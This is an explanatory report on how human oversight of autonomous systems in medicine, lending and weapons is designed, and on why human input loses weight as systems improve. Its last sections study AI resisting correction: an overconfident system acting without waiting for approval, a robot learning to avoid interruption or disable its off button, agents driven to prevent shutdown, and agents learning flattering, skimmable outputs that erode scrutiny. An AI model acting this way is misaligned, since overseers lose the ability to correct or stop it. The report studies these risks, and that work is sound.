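# Whether highly autonomous AI in healthcare, finance and defence discounts human input, and how human oversight is designed

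## What human input means when a system acts largely by itself

Human oversight of an autonomous system means directing, checking and, if necessary, stopping a machine that works without a person's approval at every step. Hospitals use such systems to screen photographs of the retina for disease, lenders use them to grant or refuse loans, and armed forces use them to guide munitions onto targets. These organisations generally promise that a person can correct the system when it goes wrong. The worry is that people will become less able to do so as the system takes over more of the work.

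Human input here means any instruction, judgement, approval, veto or correction that a person gives a system while it is in use. Discounting human input means giving it less effect on the outcome than it had before. A highly autonomous system is one that carries out many steps or makes many decisions without human input on each one.

### The five steps of a correction

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had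 disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking for when its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake. The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the collision. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

A correction of this kind depends on a sequence of five steps, the correction path: someone notices the error, judges it correctly, has the time and authority to intervene, and acts, and then the system changes course. In Tempe, the path failed at the first step because nobody was watching the road, and by the time the operator looked up, there was no time left to intervene. The operator did have full authority to brake, and the brakes worked.

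Each step depends on the ones before it, so small chances of failure compound. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole path succeeds only about 59% of the time.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, sets out a similar list of six dimensions of human control, which a NATO team developed for military AI. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. The team treated all six as matters of degree. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), cites a shorter list by Sterz and colleagues, which includes two conditions that engineers can easily forget. The overseer must have the self-control to act on a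 judgement and must want what the oversight is meant to achieve. Otherwise, someone who sees an error and has the time and means to stop it may still not act.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and the best-known scale for it comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) divides the range from manual to automatic control into ten levels, roughly as follows.

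| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision already made | Makes the whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
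| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Can stop it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and selects what to report | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Has no assured role |

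The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most for human correction because it determines whether the system acts when the person does not respond. Inattention causes a delay at level 5, where nothing happens without a response, but may leave an error uncorrected at level 6, where the action goes ahead. From level 7 upward, a person can at best repair the damage or prevent the next mistake.

The scale treats a whole job as a single task, though most jobs combine several. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In a targeting system, for example, software might collect the sensor data, pick out likely targets and rank them, while an officer must order every strike.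 Automation is then high for the first two functions and low for the last. The officer has a real veto, but relies on information the software has assembled and may be unable to see errors in it. They also noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work. They wanted designers to judge any proposed level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

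People use "autonomous" to mean different things. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) borrow a three-level scale. At the first level a system pursues objectives that people have set, at the second it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the third it develops objectives of its own. A missile battery that fires without human approval is near the bottom of this scale, because its makers set its objective, but near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's older scale. The older scale is more useful for studying correction because it ranks systems by what is left for the person to do.

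### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Its best-documented official version is American and is based on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, matches the directive's categories to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor a weapon and halt its engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. These categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in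 the early 1990s, arguably already met the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Authors use the terms inconsistently. Human Rights Watch (2013) counts some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous", repeating its earlier argument that supervision can be so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon, by contrast, maintained in a statement reproduced in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, although its directive has a category for weapons that need no operator after activation.

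A person who can only approve or reject a system's proposal may be described as on the loop or in the loop, depending on the source. Chiodo and colleagues borrow from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, and ask whether different answers from the person can lead to different outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count. A route planner that offers a driver a single route to accept or reject involves only "trivial monitoring", which they equate with a human on the loop. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver's answer is the output. The driver is most involved when the driver and the planner exchange questions and answers throughout. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone operator as *in* the loop when the operator has the same yes-or-no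 power, in this case to engage or abort.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds the term "human in command" for a person with ultimate authority over a system. Its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Many others would describe that researcher as "in the loop".

This report uses narrower definitions than most of these. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene or stop it. If neither is true, the human is out of the loop. These labels apply to individual actions rather than whole machines. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive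 said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same drone could operate either way without any change to its hardware.

An override is a person's decision that replaces the system's. In a deferral, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, as when software that processes routine reports of drug side effects passes on the ones it cannot code.

### Three ways for input to lose its force

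When a correction has no effect, the cause may be the system's behaviour, its design, or the conduct of the people overseeing it. These causes look alike from outside but need different fixes.

A system discounts human input by its own behaviour when it gives a person's correction little weight or works around it. Designers discount input earlier, when they leave few points at which a person can give it, allow too little time, or have the system ask questions whose answers change nothing. Boardman and McNeish describe the extreme case as "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, though that person lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the result. Overseers discount their own input when they check less because the machine has been reliable (automation complacency) or follow its wrong advice (automation bias). Tempe involved discounting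 both by design and by the overseer, since Uber's design left emergency braking to the operator and she was not watching.

The evidence is not equally strong for all three. Design is the easiest to examine, since rules, interfaces and accident reports show when a person could have stepped in, but Chiodo and colleagues warn that an arrangement can appear to involve people more than it does, because the machine may ignore the answers it collects from them. Testing the system's own behaviour requires an experiment in which researchers correct it and measure what changes. They can do this far more easily with AI models in a laboratory than with a working weapon or a bank's private trading software, so claims that deployed systems resist correction need particular care.

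Data on override rates are plentiful but easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and its overseer overrides ten, a rate of 1%. The overseer has caught half the errors if all ten overridden decisions were wrong, but if all ten were correct, the overseer has caught none and may have added ten new errors. A falling override rate could also mean either a better system or a less attentive overseer. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a study that independently establishes which decisions were wrong.

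### What runs largely by itself in late 2026

In medicine, the clearest examples are systems that perform narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to screen diabetic patients for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, without a clinician interpreting the image. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician review such findings to avoid false positives. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, who can correct a false positive. A false negative is harder to catch, because no one may look again until the next screening. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. The plan was for physicians to review the first renewals in each class of drug and then step back.

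Finance has gone further, at least in the number of decisions it automates. Trading programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, so the staff who run them set limits and watch totals. The American consumer lending platform Upstart reported in 2025 that about nine in ten of its loans went through without any work by its staff. When such a system wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may be the only person in a position to notice.

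The human role varies most in defence. Air defence has long been treated as a special case. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Offensive weapons are also becoming more autonomous. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can complete the whole sequence without an operator. Just Security interprets the US directive as not currently authorising such offensive weapons, and notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it does not deploy them.

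Much of the autonomy in targeting is now in software that runs well before a weapon is used. AI already automates or advises on parts of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this chain should itself be treated as a weapon system. A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planning for the new command had begun in earnest, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

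### Why operators want fewer interventions

People are left out mostly for ordinary reasons. Sheridan's *Automation* defines automation in those terms, as machines doing tasks faster, more accurately, and with less labour and other resources than people would need. The number of staff required matters as much as their wages. Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under a single operator, and those teams would need many more staff if every drone had its own pilot.

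Consistency is another attraction of automation, because human judgement drifts. Chiodo and colleagues cite research in which radiologists read prostate images more pessimistically later in the day. A program that gives the same answer at any hour has an advantage over them, although it will also repeat its mistakes.

Of the reasons for letting a system act by itself, the need for speed most directly limits human correction. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching oversight to risk, with a human in the loop where the stakes are high or moderate and on the loop where they are low. They concede that the delay caused by review can do harm in an emergency. Air defence reverses their rule, keeping the human on the loop despite very high stakes, because an incoming missile may leave no time for approval.

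Boardman and McNeish add that an enemy may jam the link to the operator, or that the systems may outnumber the people available to watch them. In such cases, they argue, the only feasible human control may be to fix beforehand where, when and against what a system may act. These limits can keep a system within bounds, but they guard against an error only if someone has foreseen it.

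## Why human input loses weight as the system becomes more accurate

Accuracy, like speed and staffing, can be a reason to leave people out of decisions. When a system makes smaller errors than the person checking it, the most accurate way to combine their judgements gives the person less weight, and that weight keeps falling as the system improves. Discounting human input can therefore be statistically sound. But this argument is about average accuracy and depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

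### Combining two estimates

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the right dose of a drug for a patient. Neither tends to aim too high or too low, so their estimates are unbiased. The error of one reveals nothing about the error of the other, so their errors are independent. A hospital combines the two by giving the doctor's estimate a weight *w* and the program's estimate the remaining 1 − *w*. Let *H* be the typical size of the doctor's error and *S* that of the program's, both measured as standard deviations. Their squares are the error variances, and the variance of the combined estimate is

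*w*²*H*² + (1 − *w*)²*S*²

It is smallest when

*w* = *S*² / (*H*² + *S*²)

The best weight on the human estimate is thus the system's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed a method for finding such weights for pairs of forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research on merging predictions. The table gives the results for a doctor whose typical error is 10 milligrams.

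| Program's typical error | Best weight on the doctor | Typical error of the combined estimate | Change in the dose if the doctor's estimate is 20 mg above the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0.50 | 7.1 mg | 10 mg |
| 5 mg | 0.20 | 4.5 mg | 4 mg |
| 2 mg | 0.04 | 1.96 mg | 0.8 mg |

The doctor is equally skilled in all three rows, but the same objection moves the dose by 10 milligrams in the first row and by less than one in the last. Without the doctor, the typical error in the last row would rise only from 1.96 to 2 milligrams, a difference too small to justify much of the doctor's time.

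These weights assume that the hospital knows both error variances, but it has to estimate them from past cases. *Forecast combinations* warns that such estimates can be far off, so the weight of 0.04 on the doctor may be wrong. The paper also notes that a plain average of the forecasts is often hard to beat.

### Disagreements over yes-or-no decisions

When a system and a person disagree about whether to operate or whether to fire a weapon, one answer has to prevail because the two can't be averaged. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the person 85% of the time, with independent errors. Assume that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and that each party is equally accurate on both. In 10,000 decisions, they will disagree about 1,850 times, and the system will be right in about 1,425 (77%) of those disagreements. If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, they will disagree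 about 1,570 times, and the system will be right in about 1,485 (95%).

Suppose a fixed rule settles every disagreement between the person and the system, without a further look at the case. Always siding with the person gives an overall accuracy of 85%, tossing a coin gives 90%, and always siding with the system gives 95%, so the best fixed rule is to ignore the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if people can improve their results simply by always following a more accurate AI, it is unclear why they should take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside.

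Under the rule, the 425 decisions in which only the person was right are decided wrongly. They make up 85% of the system's 500 errors. At 99% accuracy the system makes only 100 errors. The person could still catch the same share, 85 of them, but finding each one takes more work. Someone would have to look into about four disagreements per error caught when the system is 95% accurate, and more than 18 when it is 99% accurate. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that experts spend considerable time reconciling AI advice with their own contrary judgement, and that this burden has kept some from using the advice at all.

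An overseer who could tell which disagreements the person should win would be more accurate than any fixed rule, reaching 99.25% in the first example. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this is hard without further information. It considers parties whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the cases a party rates at 70%, 70% turn out to be positive. Any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a yes or no will do worse than the *least* accurate party in some settings, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

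Calibration is not enough because it is measured across all of a party's cases and may not hold in the disputed ones. A doctor who is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and wrong in five is well calibrated, but if the system disagrees with the doctor in exactly those five, the doctor is wrong in every dispute. The theorem's one exception is a calibrated party who is completely certain, because that party is never wrong and can always be followed safely. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes.

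This offers sound but limited support for designs with minimal human intervention. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible setting, but a particular hospital may still find a rule that works well if it has records of the human's and the system's answers and the correct ones. People are also rarely in a position to be certain, and they are sometimes wrong when they feel certain.

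### Shared errors, unequal costs and changed conditions

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since a doctor and a program may both struggle with the same blurred scan. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the doctor becomes

*w* = (*S*² − *rHS*) / (*H*² + *S*² − 2*rHS*)

If the doctor's typical error is 10 milligrams and the program's is 5, a correlation of 0.4 between their errors cuts the doctor's weight from 0.2 to about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to zero. If the program's typical error is 2 milligrams, a correlation of only 0.2 cuts the doctor's weight to zero. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for ignoring human input, and the correlation needed to eliminate its weight falls as the system becomes more accurate.

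People and machines often err in different ways. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared 145 people with five image-recognition networks at sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the underlying judgements of a person and a network, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. As a result, adding a person to a network could help more than adding a second network, even when the person was the less accurate of the two. This worked only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, and a person whose accuracy is too far below the machine's no longer improves the result, however different their mistakes.

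Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine people's answers with the networks' answers, which the people never saw. An overseer who reads the system's answer first may be swayed by it, which would make their answers more correlated and the overseer's input less useful.

The calculations so far also treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose the same system, which is right 95% of the time, and the same person, who is right 85% of the time, are screening patients for a disease. The system clears a patient, but the person thinks the patient is ill. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of illness is 23%, so the system should prevail if both kinds of error are equally bad. But if missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to treat anyone whose chance of illness exceeds one in six, so the person should prevail. With a system that is right 99% of the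 time, the chance of illness falls to about 5%, and the person should prevail only if a miss is more than 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

The argument supports overriding the system only to avoid the more harmful error. When a person would clear a patient whom the system has flagged, the serious harm of missing an illness is another reason to follow the system. In targeting, the same reasoning can justify letting a person veto strikes even if most vetoes are mistaken, provided that a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed opportunity. It does not justify letting that person order strikes that the system has advised against.

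Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, state the general principle that what a person knows has value for a decision only if it would change the action. They tested this with five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and an AI model that looked for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the cases in which a radiologist's reading improved the prediction tended, in all 25 pairings, to be those in which it improved the decision. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, the readings had estimated value for the decision in only seven pairings. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the reading had no such value about 97% of the time.

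The radiologists, images and model were the same throughout, so only the costs can explain the difference. An organisation may be wasting people's time by sending them the cases where they know most, if nothing they could report would change the outcome. However, the study treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it could not detect errors that radiologists tend to share.

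The argument is weakest when conditions change, because the weights come from past performance. Suppose the program with a typical error of 2 milligrams meets a new group of patients and its typical error rises to 20, while the doctor's is still 10. The best weight on the doctor rises from 0.04 to 0.8. A hospital that keeps the old weight will have a typical error of about 19 milligrams, against 9 with the new one. Forecasters deal with this by recalculating weights from recent errors. *Forecast combinations* notes that too short a record makes the weights erratic, and that such methods do poorly when conditions are stable. Forecasters also can't update the weights until errors are known, and a lender may need months or years to learn that its loans have gone bad.

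Human input does not necessarily help when an AI meets cases unlike those it learned from. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did no better on such cases than the AI alone, across three difficult tasks.

### Learning to defer

Deferral decides case by case whether the model should answer, whereas a single weight treats every case alike. In its older form, known as rejection learning, the model declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this rule ignores how well the person who takes over would do. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas (skin cancers) that lack the usual pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

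Their alternative, learning to defer, builds the person's performance into the model's training. Training penalises the model for its own error when it predicts and for the person's error when it passes an example to the person. The model therefore learns to pass the cases on which the person is likely to do better. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every example.

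*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule that maximises the combined accuracy of the system and the person. The system defers to the person if the probability that the person would be correct on a case with the same features is at least as high as the probability that the system's best answer is correct.

To apply the rule, designers need to know how accurate the person is on each kind of case, not only overall. Measuring this requires a sample of past decisions along with the correct answers. The person may also have information that the system lacks, such as the results of a physical examination. The system then has to predict when that information will help without being able to see it.

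As the system improves, there are fewer cases where a person is more likely to be right than the system, so it defers less often. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time in every group of cases. The system has a 99% chance of being right on 40% of cases, 90% on another 30%, 80% on another 20%, and 60% on the last 10%. It defers the last two groups to the person, which is 30% of the work, and this raises overall accuracy from 88.6% to 92.1%. If further training raises the system's accuracy on those two groups to 90% and 80%, it defers only 10% of the work. Once it passes 85% on the hardest group, it defers nothing, even though the person's accuracy hasn't changed.

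A system that defers few cases to humans is not necessarily well designed. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs with a simulated human annotator who was right about 95% of the time. Their most accurate version classified 52% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the annotator, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. A rival method, which compared separately trained models of the system's and the annotator's reliability, classified 79% itself, but its combined accuracy was lower, at 95.1%.

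In another of their tests, training produced a model that never deferred to the experts. They had adapted an earlier training method from Madras and colleagues and paired the model with simulated experts who were perfect on some categories of image. The model fitted its training images so closely that its measured error on them approached zero, while the experts' error stayed the same. Because the training procedure measured the model's accuracy on images it had already learned, it never favoured deferring, even though a comparable network trained alone got nearly one in ten new images wrong.

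Deferral also changes how errors are corrected. The system, instead of a person, first flags that something may be wrong. The person sees only the cases it passes on, and so never sees the errors it makes with confidence. The organisation also doesn't learn how people would have handled the cases the system kept, so its record of their abilities goes out of date, and the abilities themselves may fade without practice. Research has begun to relax the assumption that the expert is fixed and always available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have too many cases waiting.

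### What experiments find when people and AI decide together

On average, experiments support giving the decision to either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

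In decision tasks, where participants chose among set options, the combinations performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better party. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they performed 0.19 standard deviations better. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving, refusing and stopping are all decision tasks, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one for oversight.

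Whether people or the AI were more accurate to begin with mattered even more. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone. In one group of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human input helps most where people are more accurate than the AI, and such cases become rarer as AI improves.

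These findings may not apply directly to oversight. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The studies therefore tested people who decide every case, and they reveal little about a supervisor who intervenes once a month. Many of the experiments also used a single measure of overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves argue that people may be worth including in fields such as radiology, even beside a more accurate AI, if they prevent rare and very serious errors. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

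Newer evidence again shows that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, or 0.20 worse when outlying experiments were removed. Hardly any of these studies were in the earlier analysis, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other features of those experiments.

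The average has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than the model alone. The paper links such gains to a habit of questioning the model, checking its errors and relying on it only as much as is warranted. Together, the experiments support giving people a distinct job, such as watching for a particular kind of serious error, rather than a second vote on every decision.

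### When approvals become training data

Every calculation above needs a measure of the system's accuracy that does not depend on the person whose input is in question. Developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often use other measures, such as how many tasks the agent completes and how often users object. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe how this could make careless oversight reinforce itself.

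The loop begins when an overseer, tired after many requests, approves a plan because its explanation reads well. The developers count the approval as a success and use it in training. The system then learns to produce whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make overseers less likely to check carefully, so their next approvals are even weaker evidence that the work was right.

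A rising approval rate, like a falling override rate, may only mean that the overseer is less attentive. If an agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 actions and its overseer rejects 100 of them instead of 425, its apparent accuracy rises from almost 96% to 99%, though the agent has not changed. An organisation that used this figure to decide how much weight to give the overseer's input would reduce that weight when the overseer was already catching fewer errors.

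The full loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not report an experiment in which a system goes through it. They do cite evidence for some of its parts, including research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. The loop could arise even if developers did not intend to weaken oversight and the system had no incentive to avoid correction. It would be much weaker if developers trained on independently checked outcomes.

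Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines, because a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. Low user ratings would discourage outputs that undermine oversight only if users disliked those outputs, and the research on flattery suggests that they often like them.

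Two of their proposals would help test the hypothesis. Organisations could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseers miss, to measure scrutiny directly. They could also track whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show signs of fatigue.

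## Whether AI systems themselves resist or ignore correction

In the calculations so far, an organisation decides how much a person's input should count. An AI agent that plans its own steps can also affect this, because it can wait for a decision or act without one, and obey or ignore an order to stop. In theory, a system that pursues a goal can do better by avoiding correction if it rates its own accuracy highly enough. In tests, most leading models of 2026 nearly always stop when they can confirm who is asking. Some are less reliable, and many models also obey people they should not.

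### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is most valuable to the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It moves first and can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

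Suppose the person always judges correctly. A robot that waits then gets the action's value *U* when that value is positive, and 0 when it is negative. On average this is at least as good as the better of acting at once and switching off:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot's estimate leaves some chance that the action is good and some that it is bad. By waiting, the robot gets information about the action's value from the person's decision without losing anything, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

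The result changes when the person can be wrong. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The expected values are

acting at once: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

waiting: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

Waiting is better only when the person's error rate, *e*, is lower than the system's estimate of its own chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*. The table shows the results for a person who is wrong 15% of the time.

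| System's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.5 | Wait |
| 85% | 7.0 | 7.0 | Equal |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.0 | Act |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.4 | Act |

This is the earlier rule of always following the more accurate party, but here the system applies it using its own estimate of *p*. Suppose it estimates 95%, but such actions turn out well only 60% of the time. The system acts alone and gains 2 on average, when waiting would have gained 4.5. An overconfident system therefore bypasses the person when it most needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that such a system will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. In their simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but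 reduced its value to the person, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

Higher stakes favour waiting. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the expected value for a system that is 95% confident is 4.5 if it acts at once and about 7.3 if it waits for the same person. Even a confident system therefore has reason to wait before a dangerous action, provided its objective counts the full harm.

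People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which a constant error rate ignores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person of this kind. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

*Δ* = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the action, *π*′ is the rate at which that probability rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if something random, such as lightning, operated the switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where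 waiting is not worthwhile because a child with an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

The model covers a single decision and assumes that the robot's goal is the person's benefit and that the person's decision is the robot's only further source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where each side knows things the other does not, and finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less often. Better information for overseers therefore does not guarantee that a system will defer to them more often.

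### What the theorems on interruption prove

A system is interruptible if people can halt it when they decide to, without the system resisting. This is harder to ensure in a system that keeps learning, because it may learn from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half the times it goes outside, it rains and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it loses the reward. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, because the interruptions seem to be part of the task. Such a robot might also learn to disable its off button.

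Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property. Q-learning rates an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops lower the rating of the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this by having Sarsa use an action the agent would have chosen itself in place of the forced one.

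Their proofs for these two methods assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action indefinitely. A patient's death or a bank's collapse breaks the assumption that every situation remains reachable. The agent must also ignore some presses of the button at first, because constant interruption could prevent it from exploring. The chance that a press works approaches certainty only over time. They also proved a weaker result that covers a much wider range of environments, but for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They left open whether the fix extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of rating actions. Developers generally use such methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

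*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reached more pessimistic results about agents that plan ahead. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that an agent satisfying six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause it if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. Here "prefers" describes a pattern in the agent's choices and does not imply that it has feelings.

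An agent with no preference either way would avoid the problem, but Thornley showed that such an agent is hard to build if it can rank every pair of outcomes. For example, an agent whose goal is to discover as many facts as possible might run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairings, and in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

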